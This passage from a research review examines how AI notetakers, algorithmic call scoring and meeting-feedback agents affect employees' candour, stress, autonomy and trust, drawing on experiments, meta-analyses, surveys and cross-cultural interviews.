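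Two experiments with live monitoring over Zoom dealt with this weakness. Students at a university in the north-eastern United States worked in small groups to invent themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an AI supposedly followed what they said and typed. After exactly three minutes, they received a message saying that they were not coming up with enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to think up attractions for one part of the park. The "AI Technology Feed" was a Zoom account that the researchers had set up, with no real AI behind it.

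In the original version, the research assistant entered the online room to give the message aloud, while the AI account stayed throughout and sent it in writing. In the stricter version, both observers appeared as a name without video, stayed throughout and sent written messages.

| | Original: AI | Original: person | Stricter: AI | Stricter: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 81 | 76 | 60 | 57 |
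| Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Average number of ideas | 6.07 | 8.37 | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Autonomy (1 to 7) | not measured | not measured | 3.91 | 4.61 |

Students who thought an AI was watching had 27% fewer ideas than those who thought a human was watching in the original version of the experiment (d = 0.52), and 20% fewer in the stricter version (d = 0.43). With a d of 0.43, a randomly chosen student under human monitoring would have more ideas than one under AI monitoring about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the observer made no difference. The difference in autonomy was larger (d = 0.70).

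The complaints are harder to interpret. One student wrote that the AI "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things", and may well have been right, since the message depended on the clock. The experiments therefore show how people react to possibly undeserved criticism, and people might respond differently to an AI that gave accurate praise. Students may also have been too polite to criticise a research assistant, especially in the original version, where they had met the assistant, but politeness cannot easily explain why they had fewer ideas.

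Loss of autonomy doesn't explain that either. In the stricter version, students who felt less autonomy complained more, as Schlund and Zitek expected, but they came up with about as many ideas as the others. Schlund and Zitek suggest that the AI may have made students uneasy or distracted them. The cause matters to employers because distraction might fade as people get used to a notetaker, while resentment at losing control might not.

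In *I'll be Watching You*, Schlund and Zitek (2021) had earlier reported four studies in which people felt that AI invaded their privacy more than human managers did. Some of the data may be the same, so these studies should not count as separate confirmation.

### When the purpose is development

The largest of the four studies, with 814 online participants, is the closest to a real use of AI at work. Participants imagined selling products by telephone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Schlund and Zitek randomly varied whether an algorithm or a person analysed the calls, and whether the purpose was to evaluate the seller's performance or to give feedback for development. Participants then rated their autonomy and their intention to quit, both from 1 to 7.

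| Who analysed the calls, and why | Autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, to evaluate | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Person, to evaluate | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Algorithm, to develop | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Person, to develop | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person (d = 0.30). They also had a slightly stronger intention to quit (d = 0.18), but this difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.07). When the purpose was development, people felt slightly more autonomy and had a slightly weaker intention to quit under the algorithm, but neither difference was statistically significant.

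The purpose of the monitoring affected employees' intention to quit more than whether software or a person did it. Using the algorithm for development instead of evaluation lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points, compared with 0.28 points when a person took over the evaluation. On this evidence, a company worried about resignations would do better to stop using AI scores in performance reviews than to have managers listen to the calls instead.

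Schlund and Zitek explain the difference with the example of a smartwatch that counts steps and misses a bicycle ride. People who use the watch for their own fitness can ignore the error. If an insurer uses the count to set their premium, they can't ignore it, and may start walking instead of cycling. Likewise, a salesperson who knew that a customer had gone to find a credit card could ignore an AI's negative feedback about the long silence, but only if nobody else was relying on the score.

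This may also resolve an apparent contradiction. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments that people accepted tracking at work more readily when technology alone did it than when humans did. Participants worried less about negative judgement, and so felt more autonomous. Software may seem less threatening than a person when nobody will judge the result, but more threatening when the result has consequences and people cannot explain themselves to the software. The call-centre results fit this explanation, although the two teams asked people different questions.

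In many products, software scores a call and a manager reads the score. According to Schlund and Zitek, Raveendhran and Fast's participants felt freer when an algorithm gave them feedback on their tracked behaviour than when a person did. This finding favours a design in which only the employee sees the feedback.

Schlund and Zitek point out that employers could not plausibly present software for catching misconduct as a way to help employees develop. They also warn of a backlash if an employer promises to use the data for development and then uses it for evaluation. The engineer who admitted a mistake in a design review would have had good reason to feel deceived if her company had introduced its notetaker as a coaching tool.

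### Monitoring and cheating

In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) gave tasks to 200 employees in the United States and warned half of them to expect electronic surveillance. When all of them then had an opportunity to cheat, the monitored half were more likely to do so. The monitoring was electronic surveillance in general, with no mention of AI. The article, written for managers, gives no cheating rates, so it does not show how large the effect was.

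The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for what they do. When asked follow-up questions, monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority figure overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. People who feel this way may rely less on their own conscience and do things they would normally consider wrong.

Thiel and colleagues also varied how fairly they treated participants by changing how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether people received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt they were treated justly. This supports the theory that fair procedures make monitoring easier to accept, but the test was harsh, because withholding promised money gives people a motive to cheat whether or not they are monitored.

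In a separate survey of more than 100 American employees, those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey cannot show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first, but the experiment makes it more plausible that monitoring contributes to misconduct.

Thiel and colleagues acknowledge other research that found monitoring can deter particular offences, such as theft by restaurant workers. Deterrence works when people know exactly what the employer is looking for and expect a quick response. A filter that stops employees from emailing card numbers meets both conditions, but there is less reason to expect a searchable archive of every meeting to improve conduct, because it meets neither.

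How supervisors use the data also seems to matter outside imagined call centres. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of monitoring and relations between supervisors and their staff. When supervisors used monitoring for control, employees performed worse and broke more rules.

### A virtual co-host for quieter participants

AI can also analyse a meeting to benefit the people in it. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a "virtual co-host" to help quieter people join the conversation. They tested it with 68 students from American institutions, in 12 groups of four to seven. Each group met by video for up to half an hour to rank 15 objects by usefulness in a lifeboat, with a randomly chosen member as host. Seven groups had the co-host and five did not.

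The co-host appeared in the meeting like any other participant and announced that it would be "observing conversational dynamics". It recorded only how long each person spoke, but the researchers kept the announcement vague to find out whether people would feel watched. After at least eight minutes, the software privately asked people who had spoken less than average whether they felt able to express themselves, whether other members were inhibiting them, and whether they had any anonymous advice for the host. If someone reported a problem, it privately sent the host a chart of speaking times with suggestions. It could also tell the person who had spoken most to let others contribute.

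None of the 18 people whom Houtti and colleagues interviewed afterwards reported bad feelings about being observed. Of the 17 who received the questions, ten disagreed that the co-host was distracting and four agreed. One participant thought they would be more honest with the co-host than with a person because it was inanimate. These responses contrast with the complaints about AI in the theme park experiments, perhaps because the co-host asked quiet students how they felt instead of telling them they were not doing enough.

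The interviews are weak evidence about the effects of recording because every participant, with or without the co-host, knew that the researchers would record parts of the session. The comparison therefore shows what happened when an AI observer joined a meeting that people already expected to be recorded. Nobody's boss was present either. One student warned that a boss who disliked someone could use the speaking times against them.

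Almost all the interviewees preferred a system that asked them before it acted. Some worried about mistakes, but when the researchers told them to assume the AI could read their feelings perfectly, they still wanted it to ask. Making the AI better at inferring emotions would therefore not remove their objection to it acting without asking.

Groups with the co-host reported fewer problems with communication and status differences, but they rated discussion quality and teamwork about the same as the other groups. The researchers compared the 68 students as if they were independent, although students in the same meeting shared a host and arguments. With only 12 groups, one or two bad meetings could have changed the result considerably. Assignment was only partly random, because the researchers sometimes chose a condition to keep the numbers balanced and later added two groups with the co-host.

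Behaviour did not improve along with the ratings. Two of the three talkative participants interviewed had missed all the co-host's messages. The third felt they were already being fair, but a quieter person in the same meeting was frustrated with that participant. One host did 69% of the talking and finished the meeting in about 13 minutes, compared with 28 for the typical meeting. The host saw no need to change and said nobody had been "hogging the talking time".

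The ratings were much the same when Houtti and colleagues left out the groups that the co-host had advised. They suspect a placebo effect, in which people rated the meetings better simply because an AI was there to help. An employer that judged a meeting tool by a satisfaction survey could mistake such an effect for a benefit of the tool's advice. Speaking time can also mislead. More than eight minutes into a meeting, one student had spoken for only ten seconds, but later said that the meeting had been going well without them.

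### A feedback agent in the laboratory and at a firm

The same group then tried to make feedback harder to ignore. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Emily on OpenAI's small language model GPT-4o-mini. Cisco, which sells meeting software, funded the work.

After a meeting, Emily asks each person privately for feedback and passes on only what they approve, without their name. Before the next meeting, each person discusses the feedback they received with Emily and sets a goal, such as leaving room for others to speak. Emily then asks them to recall a time when they failed to do this. Psychologists call this method the induced hypocrisy procedure. It relies on the fact that people who notice a gap between their values and their behaviour often try to close it. The goal stays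 on the person's screen during the meeting.

Houtti and colleagues tested the agent in a laboratory study with groups of friends and colleagues, and then in real meetings at a consulting firm with about 60 employees in New York and Delhi.

| | Laboratory | Consulting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 people in 7 groups | 10 employees |
| Meetings | Two group puzzles of up to 25 minutes | Real team meetings, mostly of two people |
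| People who gave feedback through Emily | 20 of 28 | 4 of 10 |
| Median rating of Emily's influence (0 to 1) | Rose from 0.13 to 0.75 | Rose from 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Ratings of meeting quality | Better on four of five measures | No measurable change |

In both places, people held one meeting after a short message from Emily and a later one after the full conversation. The order never varied, so practice could explain some of the laboratory improvement. The researchers reduced this risk by recruiting people who already knew each other and using two different puzzles, one about survival at sea and one a murder mystery.

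Houtti and colleagues write that Emily made speaking times more balanced, but their tests leave this uncertain. They measured balance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody speaks for the same amount of time and rises as a few people do more of the talking. Balance tended to improve across the seven groups, but chance would produce a pattern at least as favourable about one time in nine. A second analysis, of each person's share of the talk, was also inconclusive. A modest effect is quite possible, and a larger study might confirm it.

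At the firm, only one of the ten employees used Emily to give substantive criticism. Three others sent nothing but praise. Employees rushed through the conversations because they had another meeting or client work waiting. Several found questions about inclusion out of place in a quick check-in about the day's tasks. The usual meeting was also between a supervisor and one junior colleague, so feedback could not be anonymous.

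Junior and senior staff saw the agent differently. Some employees liked the idea of criticising a colleague without a confrontation, and the benefit was clearest to juniors, who find it hard to criticise a manager. Senior staff worried that people who avoided confrontations would never learn to handle difficult clients. One thought they worded criticism more carefully when they were accountable for it. Others wanted to see the person's reaction so they could adjust what they said.

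Some employees still found Emily useful in private. When one senior employee gave a hurried answer, Emily pressed for a better one. The employee then realised that they had expected too much of a less experienced consultant for months, and decided to go back to the basics at the next meeting. The exchange helped because it made a busy person stop and think, and it did not require monitoring the consultant.

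### From short experiments to years at work

These experiments give good reason to think that people's reactions to monitoring can depend on its purpose and on who or what they believe is watching. They are much weaker evidence of how large these effects would be in a real job. The students lost nothing by producing fewer theme park ideas, but an employee who produces less might lose a bonus, so performance might fall less at work than it did in the experiments. Employees might instead resist in less visible ways, such as moving sensitive conversations out of recorded meetings.

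The stakes matter even more for candour. The students had little reason to keep quiet, because a poor idea for a theme park could not damage their careers, whereas the engineer in the design review risked her performance rating. None of the studies by Schlund and Zitek, Thiel and colleagues, or Houtti and colleagues was designed to measure whether employees hide mistakes or doubts when a meeting is recorded. The students' lack of discomfort with a virtual co-host is therefore weak evidence of how openly a team would speak if its manager could search the transcript.

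Imagined scenarios have a different weakness, which is that participants can say they would leave a fictional call centre without facing any consequences. The average answer was above the midpoint of the scale in all four conditions, perhaps because many participants disliked the thought of telephone sales. The differences between the conditions are still informative because everyone imagined the same job, but they are not forecasts of resignations.

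Participants in a scenario also have little reason to doubt a promise that an algorithm will only help them develop, whereas real employees know whether their employer kept earlier promises and can watch what happens to the first colleague with a bad score. A reassuring announcement might therefore work less well at a company with a record of broken promises, and stop working once a manager quotes an AI score in a pay discussion. Experiments that last less than an hour cannot measure these effects.

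The effects could also fade over time, because people may forget about an AI notetaker after a few weeks, as office workers forget about a security camera. Schlund and Zitek collected their data before people had much experience of ChatGPT. Employees who now use AI every day may find an AI observer less strange, or may know more about its mistakes. The three-week study at the consulting firm included only one meeting per person with the full system, too few to show whether Emily's influence would have lasted.

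None of these three teams compared cultures. Schlund and Zitek, and Thiel and colleagues in their 2022 work, studied people in the United States, and the participants in the virtual co-host study were also there. Houtti and colleagues caution that quiet participants might not answer the co-host honestly in cultures with high power distance, where criticising a host could seem disrespectful. The consulting firm had staff in both the United States and India, but Houtti and colleagues collected no demographic details, to protect people's anonymity, and focused their interviews on the organisation. With ten participants, a comparison between New York and Delhi would have shown very little.

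## Pooled studies and workforce surveys on stress, satisfaction and performance

Researchers estimate how much monitoring affects employees in general by pooling earlier studies or surveying thousands of workers. A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to more precise ones. It can also compare groups of studies, such as workplace and laboratory studies.

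*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples. Both drew on much the same literature, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation. They cover older tools such as call monitoring, keystroke counts, cameras and location tracking. The first literature search ended in 2019 and the second in April 2022, before language models were common at work.

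### How large the average effects are

Both teams report their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A positive correlation for stress means monitored people are more stressed.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (21 samples, 3,467 people) | 0.11 (34 samples, 8,194 people) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples, 3,044 people) | −0.10 (16 samples, 3,258 people) |
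| Performance | 0.05 (37 samples, 6,304 people) | −0.01 (32 samples, 9,497 people) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | no separate figure | 0.09 (11 samples, 2,815 people) |

Counterproductive behaviour means deliberately breaking an organisation's norms, for example by working slowly, wasting its resources or humiliating colleagues. Chance could easily explain both figures for performance and the smaller one for job satisfaction, but not the other four.

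Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one thing that goes along with variation in another. The second stress correlation is 0.11, and its square is about 0.012, so monitoring accounts for roughly 1.2% of the differences in stress between people.

If the monitored and unmonitored groups are equally large and stress follows a bell curve in each, the correlation of 0.11 puts their averages 0.22 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen monitored worker would then be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. With the higher correlation of 0.19, the chance is about 61%.

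These effects are small. Siegel and colleagues argue that they still matter because many people are monitored for hours a day over many years. That is plausible, but people might also get used to monitoring, and Ravid and colleagues list this among the unanswered questions.

The correlation between monitoring and stress also varies a good deal across settings. The spread that Siegel and colleagues report implies a true correlation above roughly 0.34 in a tenth of settings and below −0.12 in another tenth, where monitored people are less stressed than unmonitored people. Ravid and colleagues found a much narrower range, from 0.15 to 0.23 in the middle 80% of settings, and concluded that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics. That conclusion looks too strong given the later and larger set of studies.

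### Which features change the effects

Some studies compare two kinds of monitoring rather than monitored and unmonitored people. Ravid and colleagues pooled these studies separately. They call monitoring more invasive if it covers more of what people do, singles out individuals instead of reporting on groups, or gives people less control over how and when it happens. More invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes to work (−0.17), less sense of autonomy (−0.22) and worse performance (−0.22), though only six samples measured performance.

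Transparency, meaning how much employees know about the monitoring, correlated with better attitudes (0.24). It correlated more strongly with job satisfaction (0.38) and feeling supported (0.37), each based on four or five samples. Control over the monitoring had about the same overall benefit as transparency. Only two samples tested whether transparency reduces stress, too few for the researchers to analyse. An employer that fully explains its AI notetaker can therefore expect a better reception, but there is no pooled evidence that the explanation will reduce stress.

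Attitudes varied with the stated purpose of monitoring. Monitoring to appraise performance or prevent losses was associated with worse attitudes (−0.20), while monitoring for safety or administrative records was associated with very slightly better ones (0.05, from three samples). Attitudes looked better still when monitoring was for employees' development, but results varied so much across the three samples that the average means little. None of the studies of developmental monitoring measured stress, and Siegel and colleagues also had too few such studies to analyse stress or satisfaction. The pooled research on stress therefore neither supports nor contradicts the call-centre experiment described earlier, in which people reacted much better to AI analysis for development than for evaluation.

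Surprisingly, Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave people feedback, and −0.02 when it did not. They suggest that employees may not find automatic feedback helpful. However, all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. The gap may therefore reflect only the difference between laboratory and workplace settings, rather than any harm from feedback.

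The evidence on performance targets has a similar problem. Monitoring was much more strongly associated with lower job satisfaction when people had a target to meet (−0.25) than when they did not (−0.08), but the first figure comes from two samples totalling 120 people.

### Whether monitoring raises performance

The pooled evidence gives little support to employers' usual justification for monitoring, that it makes people work better. Siegel and colleagues had predicted a benefit but found an average correlation of −0.01 between monitoring and performance, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.03. Even at the top of that range, monitoring would account for less than 0.1% of the differences in performance. The result was the same for the quantity and quality of work.

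The working paper by Ravid and colleagues is more favourable, reporting a small positive correlation between monitoring and performance of core tasks (0.11), though none with extra efforts such as helping colleagues. The correlation with performance was positive when employees knew a reason for the monitoring, such as appraisal (0.08) or safety and record-keeping (0.20), but not when they had no explanation (−0.05). However, the team's later journal version concluded there was no evidence that monitoring improves performance, so the earlier figure should be treated with caution. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a more recent review of research on digitally managed work, describes the evidence for such benefits as limited and dependent on context.

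An average near zero could still include gains in some jobs and losses in others. In *The Invisible Eye?*, Bhave (2014) studied call centres and found that calls were better where supervisors assessed them more often. This is important counter-evidence because it concerns monitored speech. If supervisors checked their weakest staff most often, the real benefit may have been larger than it looked. Siegel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which airline captains used less fuel, especially when they had a specific limit to meet.

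Fuel use and call quality are fairly easy to measure and close to what the employer wants. Monitoring can backfire when the work is harder to measure or the measure is further from the employer's goal. Siegel and colleagues cite research showing that employees concentrate on the monitored parts of their work and neglect the rest. An engineer whose software scores her talk time could raise her score by talking more, without improving the housing she is designing.

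Misconduct could cancel out other gains from monitoring. Monitoring and counterproductive behaviour have a positive correlation of 0.09, the opposite of what employers intend. This fits the experiment in which people who expected surveillance cheated more, but the two findings are not entirely independent, because the pooled studies include earlier work by the same team. All but one of the samples came from outside the laboratory, so in most cases the misconduct may have come before the monitoring.

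### How surveillance might cause distress

In *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) surveyed a national sample of 3,508 Canadian workers. Earlier research had concentrated on jobs with a long history of monitoring, so they devised a measure of workers' overall sense of being under surveillance that they could use with nurses or accountants as easily as with call-centre agents. The measure records perception, so two colleagues with the same software could answer differently, and someone unaware of a hidden recorder would not report it.

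They then tested whether three sources of stress could explain the link between surveillance and well-being: pressure at work, loss of autonomy and violations of privacy. Workers who felt more watched reported more of all three, and those who reported more of them also had more psychological distress. Once the model took the three into account, surveillance had no remaining link with distress. If these links are causal, an employer that kept its demands reasonable, left people free to organise their work and respected their privacy could avoid most of the distress linked to surveillance.

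Surveillance also lowered job satisfaction through the same three paths, but it had a direct positive link with satisfaction that offset the harm. Suppose, for example, that each extra point of perceived surveillance goes with 0.3 points less autonomy, and each lost point of autonomy with 0.4 points less satisfaction. That path lowers satisfaction by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 points. If the direct link raises it by 0.12 points, a simple comparison of surveillance and satisfaction finds no relationship, even though workers have lost autonomy.

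This may help explain why the pooled figures for job satisfaction are so close to zero. The direct benefit could come from people who feel a record protects them or proves their effort, or from well-organised employers that happen to monitor more.

### Surveys that ask about trust

Neither meta-analysis gives an average effect on trust. Siegel and colleagues chose their four outcomes partly because researchers had measured other outcomes less often, and Ravid and colleagues list employees' views of management among the outcomes that still needed study. Individual surveys provide more direct evidence.

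The Dais' *Monitoring Remote Work in Canada* (2023) surveyed remote workers and found that 72% of monitored employees with complete written information about the monitoring trusted their employer, compared with 54% of those with partial information or none. Only 30% of monitored employees had complete information, and the share was no higher in Ontario, where a new law already required employers to have a written policy.

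With those group sizes, the gap of 18 percentage points is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, so a correlation that sounds negligible can reflect a difference most managers would notice. But written information may not be the cause of the gap. Trustworthy employers probably explain themselves better in other ways too, and employees who trust their employer may be more likely to call a short policy complete.

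A written policy may also fall well short of what employees mean by openness. According to ESCP, a business school involved in another Canadian project, over 80% of the employees surveyed reported at least one form of electronic surveillance, and only 4% considered their employer fully transparent.

European evidence comes from a less typical group, the 435 online crowdworkers surveyed in three waves for *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025). Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through websites. The study measures trust, privacy concerns and fairness, as well as whether people comply or resist. It emphasises decontextualisation, in which software evaluates work without taking account of its circumstances. Repeated surveys are better than a single one for working out what came first, but a crowdworker may never meet a manager, so trust in a platform is a poor guide to whether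 an engineer trusts the manager who rates her.

Surveys that cover more countries tend to ask simpler questions. According to Isarta's *Workplace surveillance*, the payroll company ADP surveyed 38,000 employees in 34 countries and found that nearly a third felt monitored at work, with no difference between remote and office staff. The result shows how common the feeling is, but not whether those employees trust their managers less.

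### Stressful jobs and suspicious workers

According to the LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*, more than two-thirds of American workers are under electronic monitoring, and those whose productivity employers monitor more intensively report more anxiety, more work at unsafe speeds and more serious injuries. This correlation does not show that monitoring causes stress. Monitoring may push people to work dangerously fast, but employers may also monitor jobs that were already stressful and dangerous, because fast, repetitive work is the easiest to count.

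Suppose a company has 100 call-centre agents, 60% of whom are stressed, and 100 designers, 30% of whom are stressed, and that monitoring has no effect on anyone's stress. If the company monitors 80 of the agents and 20 of the designers, 54 of its 100 monitored employees will be stressed, compared with 36 of the 100 unmonitored ones. The gap comes entirely from the choice of whom to monitor, and comparing people in the same job would remove it.

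Comparing people in the same job would not remove the effect of suspicion. An employee who already distrusts her manager may notice a recording banner that her colleagues ignore, or assume that someone reads her email when nobody does. Surveys of perceived surveillance, including the Canadian one, are especially prone to this problem. Someone having a bad month may also answer every question more negatively, which would create a link between reported surveillance and distress even if neither affected the other.

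Laboratory experiments largely avoid these problems. Siegel and colleagues found no average link between monitoring and stress in laboratories (0.00), compared with 0.16 in workplaces. They conclude that laboratories probably underestimate the harm, since participants' pay doesn't depend on tasks such as putting pegs in a box for five minutes, which one experiment used. The difference could also arise if employers monitor jobs that are already stressful and monitoring itself adds little stress. Both explanations are probably partly right. A company could help to separate them by introducing a tool in randomly chosen departments first and surveying everyone before and after.

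### Few studies of messages, and few from Asia

Very little of the pooled research concerns what people say to colleagues. Ravid and colleagues put monitoring of personal email content in their most invasive category, with other monitoring of thoughts, feelings and bodily signals. They found few such studies and gave no separate average for them, although they analysed any group with at least three samples. Most of the studies Siegel and colleagues pooled took place in laboratories or call centres. Some call-centre research concerns speech, but agents talk to customers, often about routine matters, and expect the employer to listen.

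The effect of an AI notetaker could therefore be smaller or larger than these averages. Meetings take up only part of the day and rarely have targets, so recording them should be less stressful than timing every call. But a transcript can contain doubts, complaints and half-formed ideas that a keystroke counter would not capture.

The research is also mostly American. Of the 61 studies for which Siegel and colleagues list a country, 40 were from the United States, two from Canada and eight from Britain, Germany and Iceland. The other 11 came from Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, Turkey, China (three) and Pakistan (one). None came from India or Japan. Half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier. With so few Asian studies, spread over different jobs and tools, these averages cannot show whether Asian employees find monitoring more or less stressful than Americans do.

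## Interviews with employees about recorded meetings and emotion analysis

The pooled studies rarely cover Asian workplaces or conversation between coworkers. Cardon and colleagues covered both in interviews with 50 professionals (24 Americans, 15 Chinese and 11 Germans) in May and June 2020. Participants had 15 years of work experience on average, in industries from retail to aerospace. The researchers chose early adopters of technology who had held management roles, so that each could speak as a manager and as an employee.

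Participants first watched a five-minute video about the project, with examples of virtual meeting assistants, automatic notes and tools that assess how a team works together. In interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, they then discussed which meetings nobody should record, who should see the recordings and when AI analysis would be appropriate. At least two researchers labelled the themes in each transcript. The researchers found five "tensions", where participants' views differed widely, and expected each to cause conflict as the tools spread.

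This group was probably more favourable to the tools than ordinary staff would be, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. Early adopters tend to like new technology, and managers gain from knowing more about their teams. The researchers also recorded every interview, which may have put off people who strongly object to recording.

### Candour and working relationships

One of the most common reactions was that recording makes people less open, especially if they know software will evaluate what they say. An American employee linked this to psychological safety, saying "I would definitely be more reserved about what I said." A German employee could see why analysing meetings would interest them as a manager, but did not want it because it would "destroy our corporate culture", which was based on trust.

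Another German employee thought it could be good if people chose their words more carefully with clients and colleagues. Both Germans could be right, because caution can keep people from admitting things as well as from insulting someone.

These are predictions about behaviour, since nobody compared what participants said in recorded and unrecorded meetings. In *Artificial Intelligence in Business Communication*, Getchell, Carradini, Cardon and colleagues (2022) suggest that meetings with AI might become like email, with everything on the record, and that people would then leave out what they used to say in confidence. They present this as a question for research, not a finding.

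Other participants expected AI to improve relationships. The Americans particularly liked the idea that it could identify and encourage people who rarely speak. One described meetings where one person talked 90% of the time, and thought people might take less offence if unbiased software pointed this out. In the later experiment with a virtual co-host, however, one dominant host saw no need to change, which is some reason to doubt that the software would help.

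A German interviewee had the most ambitious hope, imagining software that could predict from voices and eyes that "these two people will have a meltdown in about four weeks". Managers could then step in early. Such software would have to infer emotions, which is much less reliable than measuring how long each person talked.

### Privacy and transparency

Some participants objected to the recording itself, whatever its benefits. An American participant wanted limits so that people could still say and do things off the record, and feared a culture in which everyone became guarded. A Chinese participant disliked tools that evaluate people, saying they took away the last minute of privacy anyone still had.

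Others, particularly Americans, would give up some privacy in return for openness and practical benefits. One thought a company should explain the tools when people join and show how they lead to better teams and opportunities. Another would probably accept the analysis if they knew how the company used the data and it improved their working life.

Transparency here can mean recording employees so that the company sees more of what they do, or explaining the company's plans to them. The Americans who accepted recording usually did so on condition that the company explained its plans. An employer that cites its culture of transparency but is vague about how it uses transcripts would not meet that condition.

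### Control after the meeting

Participants overwhelmingly wanted employees to opt in before anyone recorded them. Many already asked colleagues for permission at least a day in advance. Participants agreed much less about who should control the recordings.

One American wanted to decide who could see the data. Another wanted a button to opt out during a meeting, so that the software would remove their part from the analysis, explaining, "I want to be able to openly, freely share how I feel." Few others mentioned a right to opt out. Such a right would be hard to provide in practice, because colleagues' replies often reveal what the person who opted out said. A third American suggested removing names and identifying details, even the colour of someone's shirt, before the organisation used a recording.

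Many participants wanted written rules. One Chinese manager would discuss the tools with employees, propose rules and tell staff when the algorithm was in use. One American wanted the rules to cover employees who might "go rogue" and misuse the data. Some participants suggested committees drawn from different departments and levels, perhaps with an ethicist. German and Chinese participants were much more likely to want legislators, regulators and workers' rights groups to manage the process.

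### Learning and evaluation

Most participants were more comfortable with tools for learning than with tools that could affect a performance review. A Chinese participant called personalised data "a double-edged sword" that can help people improve but makes them uneasy when managers use it to assess them. A German participant said that people never do their best work when they fear being watched or getting a bad mark. The call-centre experiment described earlier found the same preference by a different method, which makes the finding more credible.

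A few participants saw value in evaluation. One German participant thought the data could help leaders who saw less of their staff during remote work, and that employees might see it as a way to get a fair assessment.

A policy can separate learning from evaluation more easily than the software can. Getchell and colleagues rank the roles of AI from tool to assistant, monitor, coach and teammate, and warn that each step generally increases the risk to privacy and human control. Coaching comes after monitoring because software must assess how somebody speaks before it can advise them. An AI coach therefore analyses employees at least as much as a monitor does, and employees who accept one depend on the employer's promise not to use the results against them.

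### Trust in AI and trust in people

Participants' views on AI judgement depended largely on whether they thought software or people were more biased. One Chinese manager would use the tools only as a supplement, because employees work in different ways and it would be unfair to replace someone for being quiet. A German participant objected to a tool that measures conversation, essentially because a salesperson's share of the talking is a poor guide to whether the customer is satisfied.

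Participants who distrusted human judgement were more hopeful. One German had been in a leadership programme with three other candidates, who all ended up with the same position and salary. This participant believed AI would have ranked them differently: "I trust data much more than politics and the HR people." An American described a company where four to eight long-standing leaders made every decision and often ignored newcomers. This participant wanted software to show how many of other people's ideas the company adopted. Both accounts fit the earlier prediction that people whom managers overlook will be keener on a record, but two people are too few to establish it.

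### Why the three countries differed

Overall, the Americans were more optimistic about the tools, and the Germans and Chinese were more concerned about privacy. Cardon and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and suggest that privacy law, camera habits, familiarity with the tools, and cultural values could explain the differences. The table lists these explanations alongside participants' general attitudes, with uncertainty avoidance as the example of a cultural value.

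| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude | More optimistic | More concerned | More concerned |
| Experience of recorded meetings | Most | Much less | Much less |
| Cameras in online meetings | All kept them on | Many kept them off | Many kept them off |
| Privacy law | Fewer knew the rules | Nearly all mentioned European law | Fewer knew the rules |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Moderate | High | Low |

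Participants' attitudes best match their familiarity with meeting technology and their camera habits. The Americans recorded roughly 25 to 30% of their meetings on average, and many had tried transcripts, virtual assistants or AI presentation coaches. The German and Chinese participants had similar concerns and similarly little experience, although their countries have different laws and are at opposite ends of the scale for uncertainty avoidance.

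That is only weak evidence for familiarity. People who dislike recording will record fewer meetings and turn off their cameras, so attitudes may have caused the habits. Law could also affect attitudes by limiting familiarity, because European regulation and German workplace practice slow the adoption of these tools. The German and Chinese interviewees may also have had different reasons for the same concern.

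Cardon and colleagues link Chinese deference to authorities to high power distance, and German appeals to law to high uncertainty avoidance. But both groups wanted outside bodies to manage the process. If researchers can explain the same preference by whichever score is high in a country, the interviews cannot disprove the cultural explanation. A simpler explanation for the German interviewees is that they already had a strict law to appeal to. This fits the Chinese interviewees less well, because they often thought the rules still needed to be developed.

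The Chinese participants tended to worry more about privacy violations by their companies than by their government, while the Americans and Germans tended to worry more about their governments. Deference to the state therefore did not mean trust in employers, which counts against the idea that employees in countries with high power distance simply accept monitoring by their bosses. But some Chinese participants may have been unwilling to criticise their government in a recorded interview. The German result is surprising because earlier work that Cardon and colleagues cite suggests Europeans worry more about corporations.

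Fifty interviews are too few to settle these questions. Even if the researchers had chosen the 11 Germans at random and 8 had opposed a tool, the share of all similar Germans who oppose it could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 94%. Comparing Germans who had used the tools with those who had not would leave perhaps five or six people in each group. Interviewing the same Germans again after a year with an AI notetaker would be more informative, because their experience would change while their culture and, most likely, the law stayed much the same.

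### Four approaches to a recording policy

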